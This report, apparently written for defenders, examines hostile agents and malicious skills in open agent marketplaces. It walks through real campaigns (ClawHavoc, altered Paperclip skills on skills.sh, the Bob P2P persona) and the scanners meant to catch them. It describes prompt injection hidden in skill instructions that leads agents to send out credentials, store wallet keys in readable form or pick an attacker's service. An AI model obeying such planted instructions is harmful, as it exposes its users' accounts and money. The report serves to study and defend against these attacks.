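# Hostile Agents in Open Agent Marketplaces: Progressive Trust and Behavioural Fingerprinting

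## What is an open agent marketplace, and what counts as a hostile agent entering it?

An open agent marketplace is a platform or registry where almost anyone can list an AI agent, or a skill that agents install, with little or no prior approval. Both people and agents acting on their behalf browse the listings. The best-documented example is ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the number of listings nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175 on 22 June 2026, and counted 68,096 three weeks later. A campaign of hundreds of malicious skills had already come to light that February.

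### Agents, principals and skills

An agent is a large language model together with software that lets it work through a task in many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. It may also pause at set points to ask a person for approval. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are well-known harnesses.

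Words such as "plan" describe a pattern of output here, and Reid and colleagues state that they do not claim any human-like understanding or intent behind it. "Hostile agent" is similar shorthand, since the intent usually belongs to a person who built, altered or equipped the agent. It therefore matters who the agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation that it acts for and that can answer for what it does. In an open marketplace, a buyer may see the agent but have no way to find its principal.

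A skill is a package that gives an agent an ability it lacked. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that holds a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. When an agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into its context (the text the model works from) and can run the scripts with the agent's privileges. Much of a skill is ordinary prose, but it affects files, accounts and networks. A registry is the public catalogue where authors publish skills or agents and users find them.

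### Three kinds of marketplace

Most of the evidence on real attacks comes from skill registries. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, lets anyone upload a skill if their GitHub account is old enough. Releases are then subject to automated checks, user reports and moderation, according to OpenClaw's *How it works*. A second registry, skills.sh, works more like a search index. Vercel's *About skills.sh* describes it as a directory of every public skill distributed through an open command-line tool, ranked by install count. One command installs a skill on any of more than a dozen agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*. Vercel runs routine security audits but does not guarantee the quality or security of every listing.

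Directories list running agents so that other agents can find and hire them. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, trace how these listings have developed. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) began with the Agent Card, a small file at a standard web address in which an agent's operator declares what the agent can do. Newer designs try to make such declarations more trustworthy. NANDA, a project at MIT, separates what an agent's operator asserts from what an outside body has signed, so an agent that claims to be a financial adviser can present a credential from a recognised authority. The AGNTCY directory stores each record under a cryptographic digest of its contents, which exposes later tampering. Reid and colleagues judge that identity and reputation infrastructure in open environments is largely immature.

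The third kind puts registration and payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, is an example. *AgentValve* (2026) sets out a research design for such a market. A new seller pays an irrecoverable fee to obtain a first link of trust from a "TrustRoot", a designated starting point. A new buyer makes a first "seed" payment by the same route. The ledger verifies the agents' dealings, and feedback then updates the network of trust. The design treats it as normal for one client to register several agents, each with its own identifier and trust profile.

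This report distinguishes throughout between installing a skill and hiring an agent. An installed skill is a file that a registry can read before anyone runs it. A hired agent runs on someone else's machine, so the marketplace and the buyer see only its listing, its messages and its results.

### One transaction, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop wants to compare suppliers' prices, but its own agent does this badly. A developer elsewhere has built an agent that does it well, and registers it in a directory with a listing of what it does, where to reach it, and what it charges. If the directory accepts self-declared descriptions, an attacker can already exploit this step by claiming abilities an agent lacks or posing as a reputable service, which Wibowo and Polyzos call capability spoofing. They also describe a cruder trick from tool repositories, using a name almost identical to that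 of a legitimate service.

The shop's agent now searches the directory. The results depend partly on the text of the listings, so an attacker can write listings designed to appear in them. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites the ToolHijacker attack, in which malicious documents in a tool library steer retrieval and selection towards the attacker's service. The buyer's agent then chooses reasonably from a manipulated shortlist, and defences that monitor conduct during the task start too late to prevent that choice.

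Selection comes next and relies on descriptions, ratings and popularity. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) isolates the effect of descriptions. Its experiments, run on a locally built system, manipulate what agents' listings claim at registration and examine how this sways the planner, the component that assigns the work. Xiong and Zhang's findings on ClawHub show why attackers would also manipulate popularity. The top 10% of skills drew 46.93% of all downloads, so a hostile listing that climbs the ranking reaches far more agents than one that does not.

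Next, the shop's agent grants access. It might send the price agent a list of suppliers or a login to their order pages, and a hostile agent can copy whatever it receives. Installing a skill creates wider exposure. *SoK* (2026) notes of marketplace distribution generally that a malicious package can take any action the installing agent's permissions allow. A request for broad access is not enough to identify an attacker. Xiong and Zhang found wording that pointed to privileged capabilities, such as running commands or reading credentials, in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Their detector matches text and does not observe what a skill does, but the result suggests that legitimate skills also request broad access.

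Agents may make payments without a person present. A hostile seller can take the money and deliver nothing, or deliver a comparison that favours a supplier that paid the seller. Errors on the buyer's side give a hostile seller more opportunities. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then halves the limit during negotiations. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The example involves no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same gap. Once the other side has acted on the commitment, the buyer cannot reverse it alone.

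Finally, the shop's agent leaves a rating, which later buyers consult. A hostile seller can rate itself through other identities that pass for independent customers, which is called a Sybil attack. If honest buyers have rated it badly, it can abandon its identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. It may do just as well with no feedback. In June 2026, 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment, so a hostile listing without feedback looked like most others.

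### Who or what is hostile?

In the simplest case, the attacker designs an agent to do harm and lists it as an ordinary participant. The agent's principal is hostile from the start, even if the agent behaves well in its first transactions. The agent enters the marketplace with little or no record.

An honest agent that an attacker later compromises presents a different problem, because its good record is genuine. The attacker might poison the memory that the agent carries between sessions, or alter the standing instructions that define its role. *ACIArena* (2026) uses the term "malicious agent" for the latter case, in which hostile prompts are injected into the agent's profile. The literature uses the term for both an attacker's own agent and an honest one under an attacker's influence. This report distinguishes them because a marketplace would ban the attacker's own agent but might want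 to repair the compromised one.

In the remaining case, an honest agent installs a hostile skill. The agent's principal means no harm, and the hostile marketplace participant is the skill's author. Yang and colleagues distinguish a code channel, where the author hides the attack in a script, from an instruction channel, where the attack is a written instruction and the skill's folder needs no malicious program. Their example of the second is a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

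Telling hostile skills from merely dangerous ones requires judging intent as well as harm. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, risky if it is well-meant but could still do damage, and suspicious if the intent is unclear. They re-examined 157 skills from public registries that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. They confirmed 95 as malicious and reclassified 34 as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious. Any count of hostile listings depends heavily on how its compilers defined these categories.

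Malicious agent injection means placing a hostile agent or skill in a marketplace as if it were an ordinary participant. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that it follows them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that indirect prompt injection requires control of content the agent is likely to read, whereas an attack through a skill requires a way to get the skill installed. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) studies prompt injection under a threat model in which every agent is benign and the attacker controls only web pages and files, such as a malicious forum post that a user asks the system to summarise. A marketplace could not stop this attack by refusing a listing, because the attacker does not need to list anything.

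The categories overlap in practice. A skill with a hostile sentence in its instructions enters the marketplace as a participant and then works much like a prompt injection. A hostile agent, once hired, can send injected prompts to its customers. Malicious agent injection is distinct because it gives the attacker standing in the marketplace: a listing, an identity, a place in the search results and a chance to collect ratings.

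### What openness takes away

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, knows where each came from and can restrict any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment under an agreed framework. None can access another's systems, but a mediating party can vouch for members, and the framework can provide a joint log, a period for cancelling deals and a process for resolving disputes. Open environments have no central authority, so each party must verify a stranger's claims or proceed without trust.

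Moving from the second tier to the third removes several safeguards that ordinary commerce relies on. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so an agent that has cheated can return under a new identifier. There may be nowhere to seek redress, and no review board to withdraw a tool that skews its results or harvests data. Threats of dismissal or liability do little to deter an agent whose identity is temporary and whose principal is unknown.

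Actual marketplaces mix features of different tiers. ClawHub has an operator who can hide or block a listing, which is a federated feature, but who also admits strangers on little evidence. The operator's control largely stops at the catalogue. Xiong and Zhang point out that once a skill is installed, the settings of the agent's host determine what the skill can reach. A blockchain registry with no operator is closer to the open end.

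Buyers also know less about who makes the tools on offer. At the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, analysed 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to tools. Among new MCP servers, the programs that package the tools, the share with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Across all the servers in the collection, the share was 28%. Reid and colleagues describe the 6% and 62% figures as the share of agent tools with signs of AI authorship, but they cover only new servers and include those made by a person directing a coding agent. The figures suggest that producing a plausible tool now takes little human labour, including for attackers, but they do not show agents filling registries on their own initiative.

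### Two defences that rely on conduct

Progressive trust limits the damage a new agent can do while the marketplace gathers evidence about it. The agent starts with few permissions and a tight exposure limit, which is a cap on the money, data or actions it can put at risk. The marketplace promotes it in steps as its record grows, and demotes it if the record turns bad. In the furniture shop's case, the price agent might at first receive one supplier's public catalogue and a few dollars, and only much later a login. Reid and colleagues recommend exposure limits in open environments but are wary of basing trust on an agent's record. They argue that behavioural evidence takes many interactions to build and is easy for an adversary to manipulate, so the safest assumption is that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

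Behavioural fingerprinting helps a marketplace check whether the agent behind an identity is the one that earned its record, which a trust level does not show. During enrolment, the marketplace records how an agent acts and builds a statistical profile, the fingerprint, to compare with later behaviour. If an agent's behaviour stops matching its fingerprint, someone may have compromised or replaced it. A match under a new name may mean that a banned agent has returned. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) proposes a related engine, as part of a security architecture, that checks an agent's actions against its declared capabilities and objectives as well as its established patterns. The check against declared purpose can begin with the first transaction, whereas a fingerprint requires enough past behaviour for comparison.

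## How do hostile agents get in, and what have they done?

Some attackers enter agent marketplaces by publishing skills in bulk under plausible names. Others copy a popular skill and alter the copy once it has gained installs, or build a persona and a harmless record before they attack. Attackers can also write descriptions that steer an agent's choice of service, though the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments. The live campaigns described below all used skills. When an attack comes from a hired agent, investigators have no file to examine, so the shortage of such cases does not show that hired agents are safer.

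### Bulk publishing under plausible names

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the ClawHavoc campaign's first hostile skill on the ClawHub registry to 27 January 2026 and the start of mass publication to 31 January. The security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

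The attackers chose names that people would search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 automatic updaters and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's. The attackers also published the same skill many times. A separate audit, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), lists 28 copies of one updater from a single account, hightower6eu, each with a different random suffix. Publishing many copies gives a skill more chances to appear in a search, and some copies may survive when a moderator removes others.

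Many of the skills came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation. In the setup steps, the attackers told users to install a supposedly required helper program, which was the malware. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one such skill, "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged the package, which contained almost no code. The malware was on another site, and users downloaded it by following the instructions, so the attack targeted them at least as much as the agent.

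On Macs, Koi and VirusTotal identified the malware as a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies stored passwords, browser data, chat sessions and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It also targets more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware examined a sample from the first days of the campaign and thought it was probably a new strain of a different stealer, but the investigators agree on what the attackers wanted to steal. Six of the skills Koi found worked differently. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's own credentials file to an outside address. Two were working market-search tools with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of legitimate code.

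Attackers could get in easily. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that publishing required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The paper adds that no marketplace tied publications to a verified identity, so nobody could tell the attackers' accounts in advance from those of legitimate new publishers. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills would rank above genuine ones. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the early fakes reached ClawHub's front page.

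A newer variant exploits the agent's mistakes rather than the user's. A model asked to install a skill may garble the name or invent one, and an attacker can register the wrong name in advance. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reported this risk to ClawHub, which replied on 16 May. ClawHub accepted that such names endanger the supply chain, but argued that an attacker who registers one must still get a malicious release past its reviews and scans. It was considering reserving high-risk names and checking more strictly for near-identical ones.

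ClawHub's response to the February campaign was uneven. OpenSourceMalware contacted the registry's administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, several times, and reported in early February that most of the skills were still in the project's public code repository. Antiy CERT cites a community advisory of 3 February saying that maintainers had removed the relevant skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still accessible, with 14,285 downloads in total. Steinberger added a reporting feature that hides any skill reported by three different users, which Antiy CERT judged necessary but far from sufficient. ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal's tools, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

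### Why the ClawHub totals differ

Published totals for the first weeks of the campaign range from 14 malicious skills to 1,184, partly because they were counted at different times. Fortune's figure of 14 came from an early OpenSourceMalware report, and OpenSourceMalware's total had reached 386 by 3 February. The text of the audit describes 28 skills from late January and a second group of 386, but its breakdown by author includes accounts from both waves and adds up to only 386. This suggests that 386 was the total for both waves at that point.

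Antiy CERT's figure of 1,184 covers every malicious package it could find up to 5 February in ClawHub's historical repository, which kept packages that the registry had already taken down. Koi counted only the skills on the registry at the time of its audit. Dividing Antiy CERT's total by the number of skills on the registry would therefore greatly exaggerate the share that was hostile. Only 12 accounts had published all 1,184 packages, and two of them, with 677 and 390, accounted for 90%.

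When Koi updated its audit on 16 February, the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824. Their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. The security firm Bitdefender reported a higher share, about 17%. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, that figure covers the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first few weeks, so it may not describe the whole registry.

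Later figures were much lower. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* reports that the AI security firm Straiker analysed 3,505 skills and found 71 that were overtly malicious and 73 more with high-risk behaviour. Antiy CERT had counted nearly the same number of skills, 3,498, on ClawHub after the large removals of early February. Straiker therefore probably took its sample after the same clean-up, which would explain why it found so few.

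*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), an academic study, provides the most careful count. The researchers used an automated analysis on 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April and found 2,473 candidates. They then ran the candidates and reviewed the evidence by hand, confirming 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the registry. Counting every candidate as malicious would have made the total about four times as large. In Xiong and Zhang's series, ClawHub did not reach 65,175 listings until June, so the two teams may have counted listings differently.

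*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), another study of the registry, separates skills flagged by a detector, flags confirmed by human reviewers, and confirmed attacks that worked from end to end when tested. For many published totals, it is unclear which of these was counted.

| Who counted | When | What they examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
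| Koi | Published 1 February | 2,857 skills on the registry | 341 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Over 3,016 skills | "Hundreds", of which 314 from one account |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from the campaign's two waves | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | All packages in the historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 skills | 824 |
| SecurityWeek, for Straiker | Probably after the February removals | 3,505 skills | 71, plus 73 high-risk |
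| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 66,157 skills | 627 |

Most of these counts come from firms that sell security products and so gain when the threat looks large. Koi launched a scanner for ClawHub skills in the same post as its audit, and Antiy CERT advises readers to install its company's software. But their main findings support one another. Antiy CERT, VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware all name hightower6eu as the main publisher, and Koi and VirusTotal published matching hashes of the malware, so they had found the same files. The campaign's existence and method are well established, but the total depends on the date and the definition used.

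Most confirmed malicious skills are eventually removed. In a second check on 15 July, *From Instructions to Exploits* found only 23 of its 627 skills still identifiable on ClawHub, and the registry had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. Two publishers had again dominated the paper's April sample, and all their malicious skills were gone. This concentration matters more to a marketplace than the totals. If a few accounts published most of the hostile skills, a limit on what each new account could publish would have cut the campaign sharply, unless the attackers had opened more accounts in response.

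### Altering a skill after it has gained installs

A skill can be harmless when it enters a registry and hostile a week later. This happened in July 2026 on skills.sh, Vercel's skill directory, and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day. On 2 July, an attacker using the account name karli-paperclip created a GitHub organisation with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker then copied Paperclip's entire public repository into it, including the genuine skills.

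The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July, with their text still identical to the original, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding repository on 6 July and altered the skills' own instructions on 11 July. That same day, the six skills stood eighth on the directory's trending list, with 46,600 installs in total. Their names and install counts had not changed, so users could not tell from the listing that the contents were different.

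The attacker placed the hostile instructions in a secondary document. Skill authors commonly split long instructions into several files so that an agent loads each one only when needed. The main files described legitimate tasks, so a reviewer who read only those would have found nothing wrong. The agent opened the altered setup guide only when a user wanted to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills contained no harmful command but referred the agent to another skill that did.

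An agent that followed the guide ran a program that searched for credentials and sent what it found to the attacker. The program checked 127 file locations on Mac and Linux machines and 108 on Windows, including those for login keys, cloud accounts, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. These are software developers' credentials, which a thief can use to enter an employer's systems as well as the developer's own machine.

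The same attacker also tried PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, where researchers caught one malicious package in under two hours on 13 July and a second within an hour on 20 July. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills to prepare for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The comparison suggests that the delay was in detection rather than removal.

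By then the skills had accumulated more than 1.7 million installs. News coverage repeated this figure widely, but it is not a count of victims. Vercel's counter records installs, so one person or automated system can add to it repeatedly. Zenity Labs added together the counters of several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so a single user may have raised several of them at once. Some installs came before 11 July. An agent also had to open the altered guide, or install the attacker's version of Paperclip, before anything ran. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many people the campaign affected. ClawHub's download figures need the same caution, especially because attackers had inflated some of them.

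Taking down a listing does not remove copies that users have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users must delete these themselves. Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty, reserved package names, apparently held for later attacks. A scanner has nothing to detect in an empty listing, and a marketplace that treats age as evidence of good conduct would trust the listing more as it gets older.

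### Building a persona and a harmless record first

In the Bob P2P case, the attacker built trust as a publisher with a benign skill before releasing a hostile one, according to Dan Regalado, a researcher at Straiker, which found the operation. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker was a person posing as an AI agent named BobVonNeumann on Moltbook, a social network for agents, who also used the account 26medias on ClawHub. The hostile skill, bob-p2p, posed as a decentralised marketplace for software services, and the attacker used the BobVonNeumann persona to promote it to other agents on Moltbook.

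The skill's instructions directed agents to store the private keys to their owners' cryptocurrency wallets in readable form, buy a worthless token called $BOB, and route the payment through systems the attacker controlled. Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend everything in it, so an owner could lose far more than the price of the token.

The persona and the hostile skill are better documented than the damage. SecurityWeek does not report the number of installs, the sum lost, or any action by ClawHub or Moltbook. It described the campaign as still active at the time of publication. Regalado says the compromise spread further as agents worked together, with no human involved, but the article does not give the number of agents reached. Straiker describes attacks of this type as already "widely exploited", but one named operation is not enough to establish that. The operation does show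 that the method needs little skill or money.

Moltbook made the persona easy to sustain. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an analysis by the cloud security firm Wiz, which found that 17,000 people owned about 1.5 million agent accounts, or roughly 88 each. An attacker could easily use extra accounts to make a persona appear to have supporters. Wiz also gained access to about 1.5 million of the secret tokens agents used to prove who they were. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent, so an attacker could have taken over an established identity instead of building one. Moltbook has since fixed the exposed database.

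In the skills.sh campaign, a listing's contents changed after it had built up installs. In the Bob P2P case, users trusted a new product because its publisher had a good record. A marketplace could catch the change on skills.sh by checking each new version of a skill, but to prevent cases like Bob P2P, it would also need to stop publishers from carrying trust over to unrelated products.

### Writing descriptions that agents choose

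An agent that needs a service usually cannot test every candidate, so it relies on the text of the listings. To be chosen, a hostile listing has to resemble the request closely enough to reach the shortlist and then look better than its rivals.

The ToolHijacker attack achieves both by planting documents in a tool library. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, the attack makes a tool's documentation a security problem in its own right, separate from whether the tool runs safely. *Agents of Chaos*, a systematic review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), adds that deceptive descriptions can influence the parameters an agent sends as well as its choice of tool. A deceptive listing might lead the furniture shop's agent to choose a tool for comparing prices and also to send it the shop's full list of suppliers when a product name would have been enough.

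Unlike cloning and personas, this route may not need a track record. If the model chooses on listing text alone, a new agent competes on equal terms with one that has served thousands of customers. The marketplace can reduce this advantage by considering agents' records when it ranks results, but that would also make a false record more valuable.

ToolHijacker is a research attack, so there are no installs or stolen money to measure. Real campaigns have used milder versions of the same idea. In the altered Paperclip skills, the attacker described the hostile copy as the only supported way to install the tool and warned agents against the genuine package. Tran reports that Microsoft researchers have documented "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which a company hides instructions meant to make an assistant keep recommending it. In both examples the agent reads the attacker's text before it chooses,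 whereas ToolHijacker works through the library that the agent searches. These examples show that people with a commercial or criminal motive already try to steer agents' choices, but not how often agents choose a manipulated listing in a working marketplace.

### How large is the problem?

The broadest count comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026), in its threat report for the first half of the year. Between March and May, ESET analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories and found about 25,000 suspicious (roughly 2.8%) and over 3,000 malicious (roughly 0.3%). *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, over the same period, the number of suspicious skills grew from around 10,000 to about 25,000, and the number ESET blocked as malicious grew fivefold, from about 600 to over 3,000.

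Part of the rise may come from growth in the repositories or wider scanning by ESET, so a given skill did not necessarily become five times as likely to be hostile. ESET sells protection against hostile skills, as do the firms that counted them on ClawHub.

A suspicious label is weak evidence of malicious intent. ESET tags the files in each skill by what they can do, such as downloading third-party tools, reading credentials or disguising their code. Legitimate skills need some of these abilities too, as Xiong and Zhang's finding on privileged wording in ClawHub skills suggests. Even the malicious group contains different kinds of threat. Palmer explains that some toolsets are left in open repositories for unwitting users to find, while others are offered to attackers who want them. A skill that helps a criminal break into someone else's network is dangerous, but it does not deceive the person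 who installs it.

How high hostile listings rank and how long they stay available are better indicators of the danger to users than how many there are. With 0.3% of listings hostile, a user who picked skills at random would face a small risk, but downloads concentrate on the most popular listings, and attackers work to appear among them. One family of six altered skills reached a trending list and stayed in circulation for three weeks.

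### What one hostile agent can do to others

A hostile agent inside a marketplace can harm other agents that read what it writes, even if they never installed anything from it. There is less research on this than on skills. Of the 98 sources Truong-Le and colleagues kept for their review, only four dealt mainly with attacks between agents, compared with 19 on skills and supply chains.

Moltbook provides some of the few field measurements. Tran cites an assessment of the network's first 72 hours that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks. Some of the injected text could push other agents to upvote posts, follow accounts or call outside services. Researchers attributed most of the injection activity they observed to one malicious actor. The 506 attacks are attempts, not successes, and the one actor may have run many accounts. Even so, the figures show how easily a single party can reach many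 agents, since every post is potential input for every agent that reads it.

The damage depends on the permissions of the agent that reads the message. Many Moltbook accounts were personal assistants with access to their owners' email, calendars and files, and an attacker who steers such an agent can use whatever access it has. Restricting a newcomer's own permissions does not prevent this. The marketplace would also have to control whom the newcomer can write to, or what trusted agents may do after reading a stranger's message. Reid and colleagues argue more broadly that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

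A hostile agent can also do damage through the work it returns. If the furniture shop's price agent sends back a false comparison, the shop's purchasing agent may order from the wrong supplier even if it follows its own rules correctly. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* describes the same problem in systems where one agent plans and others carry out the plan. When the planner assigns a wrong subtask, the agents below it work from a false premise and can make the error larger.

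Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in stages, from when an attacker inserts malicious content to when it takes effect, and find that insertion and effect can be far apart in time and occur in different parts of a system. An agent might store a hostile instruction in its memory and act on it several sessions later. By then the hostile agent may have completed its job, collected a good rating and left. A trust system that scores each transaction when it ends would record that job as a success.

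Tran points to early research in which agents that interact repeatedly settle on shared conventions, which a small, committed minority can overturn once it passes a critical size. In a marketplace, such a convention could be a shared view of which sellers are reliable. An attacker would not need to deceive each buyer separately, because agents that rely on one another's judgements would pass the false one on.

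## How much can checks at the entrance catch?

The better scanners catch most of the malicious skills that researchers test them on, and are practical for a registry to run on every upload. They also flag harmless skills, and because malicious skills are rare, most warnings can be wrong even when the error rate is small. Approval covers a skill only as it was when reviewed. These checks do little about hired agents, because the marketplace has no file to examine.

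### What each check examines

A static scanner checks a skill's files against a set of rules without running them. A rule might flag code that reads passwords, or a command that downloads and starts a program. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's static engine took about 0.05 seconds per skill and blocked none of the benign ones, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. ClawHub combines this engine with other checks, so its screening as a whole should catch more.

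Rules work worst on attacks written in ordinary prose. On a test set of such attacks, the static versions of a Cisco scanner and an NVIDIA scanner caught 7.5% and 11.8%, respectively. With a language model added, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. The best detector in the study was an agent following a written vetting procedure, which none of the marketplaces studied had adopted. With Qwen3.6, the detector caught 93.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills (94.6%) but blocked far more benign ones (30.8%).

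Many false alarms involve skills that need sensitive access to do their job. One skill for making phone calls triggered a block because it sent its access key back to the company that issued it, which is an ordinary way to log in. Some malicious skills got through because a model detected the harmful behaviour but rated it too minor to block. The detector in *SkillScreen* (2026) sends any skill with a high score to human review. It reads only the skill's text, so it does not cover behaviour found only in bundled code.

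A sandbox is an isolated environment where a marketplace can run an item and watch what it does. The method is older than AI agents. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), researchers ran 48,332 browser extensions this way in 2014 and 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. A sandbox shows only what an item does during the test run.

Verifying the publisher shows who is behind a listing but not what the listing does. Labels alone are weak evidence even of identity. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* warns that anyone can call their skill "verified" or "official", and that enforcement depends on the marketplace. Some marketplaces check very little. For example, Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files.

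### ClawHub's screening with VirusTotal

OpenClaw's announcement describes the VirusTotal scans introduced after the February 2026 campaign. ClawHub packs a skill's files into one archive and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the files change. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uploads the archive if there is no verdict yet. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool built on Google's Gemini model, then reads the skill, starting with SKILL.md. It looks for downloads of outside code, access to sensitive data, network activity and instructions that could lead an agent to behave unsafely.

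ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict. It adds a warning to suspicious skills but leaves them available, and it blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day, in case a clean one has turned malicious. Daily rescans would have given skills.sh repeated chances to detect the altered Paperclip skills.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, and his co-authors called the screening "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. They explained that a skill containing plain-language instructions for an agent to do harm will not trigger a virus signature. Code Insight should help because it reads those instructions, but the announcement gives no detection rates for it.

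According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's audits now combine NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. They no longer include VirusTotal. In an earlier version, OpenClaw had already described VirusTotal's results as supporting data that did not replace its own analysis. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents are consistent with each other, so a powerful skill can pass if it discloses its powers and needs them.

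Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published audits and found that one scanner, SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of skills. Users cannot do much with a warning that applies to nearly half the catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that ClawHub's scanners examine different things, which helps to account for their disagreements. ClawScan's developers write on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, that several scanners combined with a judge work better than any one alone, though this is their own finding about the design they chose.

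### Running a skill to see what it does

Attackers can evade scanners that only read a skill's files, as Ji, Xu and colleagues showed in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026). Their detector, SkillDetonate, instead has an agent use the skill inside a sealed container and records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents and tracks it through files, programs and the agent's text. If the marker is sent to an outside address not on an approved list, SkillDetonate reports a leak. A second rule covers tampering, such as writing outside permitted folders or running a program from an untrusted source.

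The markers reduce false alarms, which can arise because honest skills also read keys and open network connections. Switching off the tracing raised false alarms from 2% to 16%.

With tracing on, SkillDetonate detected 97% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark and 87% of 622 real malicious skills. The rates changed little when the researchers disguised the skills. Each check took about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's static scanner.

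The 87% detection rate comes from a narrower sample than the number 622 suggests. Ji and colleagues started with 703 real skills and kept the 622 whose harm they could reproduce on a single Linux system. If the other 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the same collection of 703, only 193 skills remained. Many of the 622 must therefore be copies, and the result may largely reflect a few campaigns. The false-alarm rate rests on even less evidence. SkillDetonate wrongly flagged three of 150 benign items from the synthetic benchmark, and Ji and colleagues did not measure false alarms on real harmless skills.

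Detection rates also depend heavily on the sample and on what counts as a block. Cisco's static scanner caught 98.6% of the real skills in their original form, more than SkillDetonate did, but the static version of the same scanner caught 36.1% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was no harm to observe. This is a problem for a marketplace, because a customer's agent may run on a different model and comply. Other missed attacks needed an online service or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs hit the 15-minute time limit.

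### Approval covers the skill as it was at review

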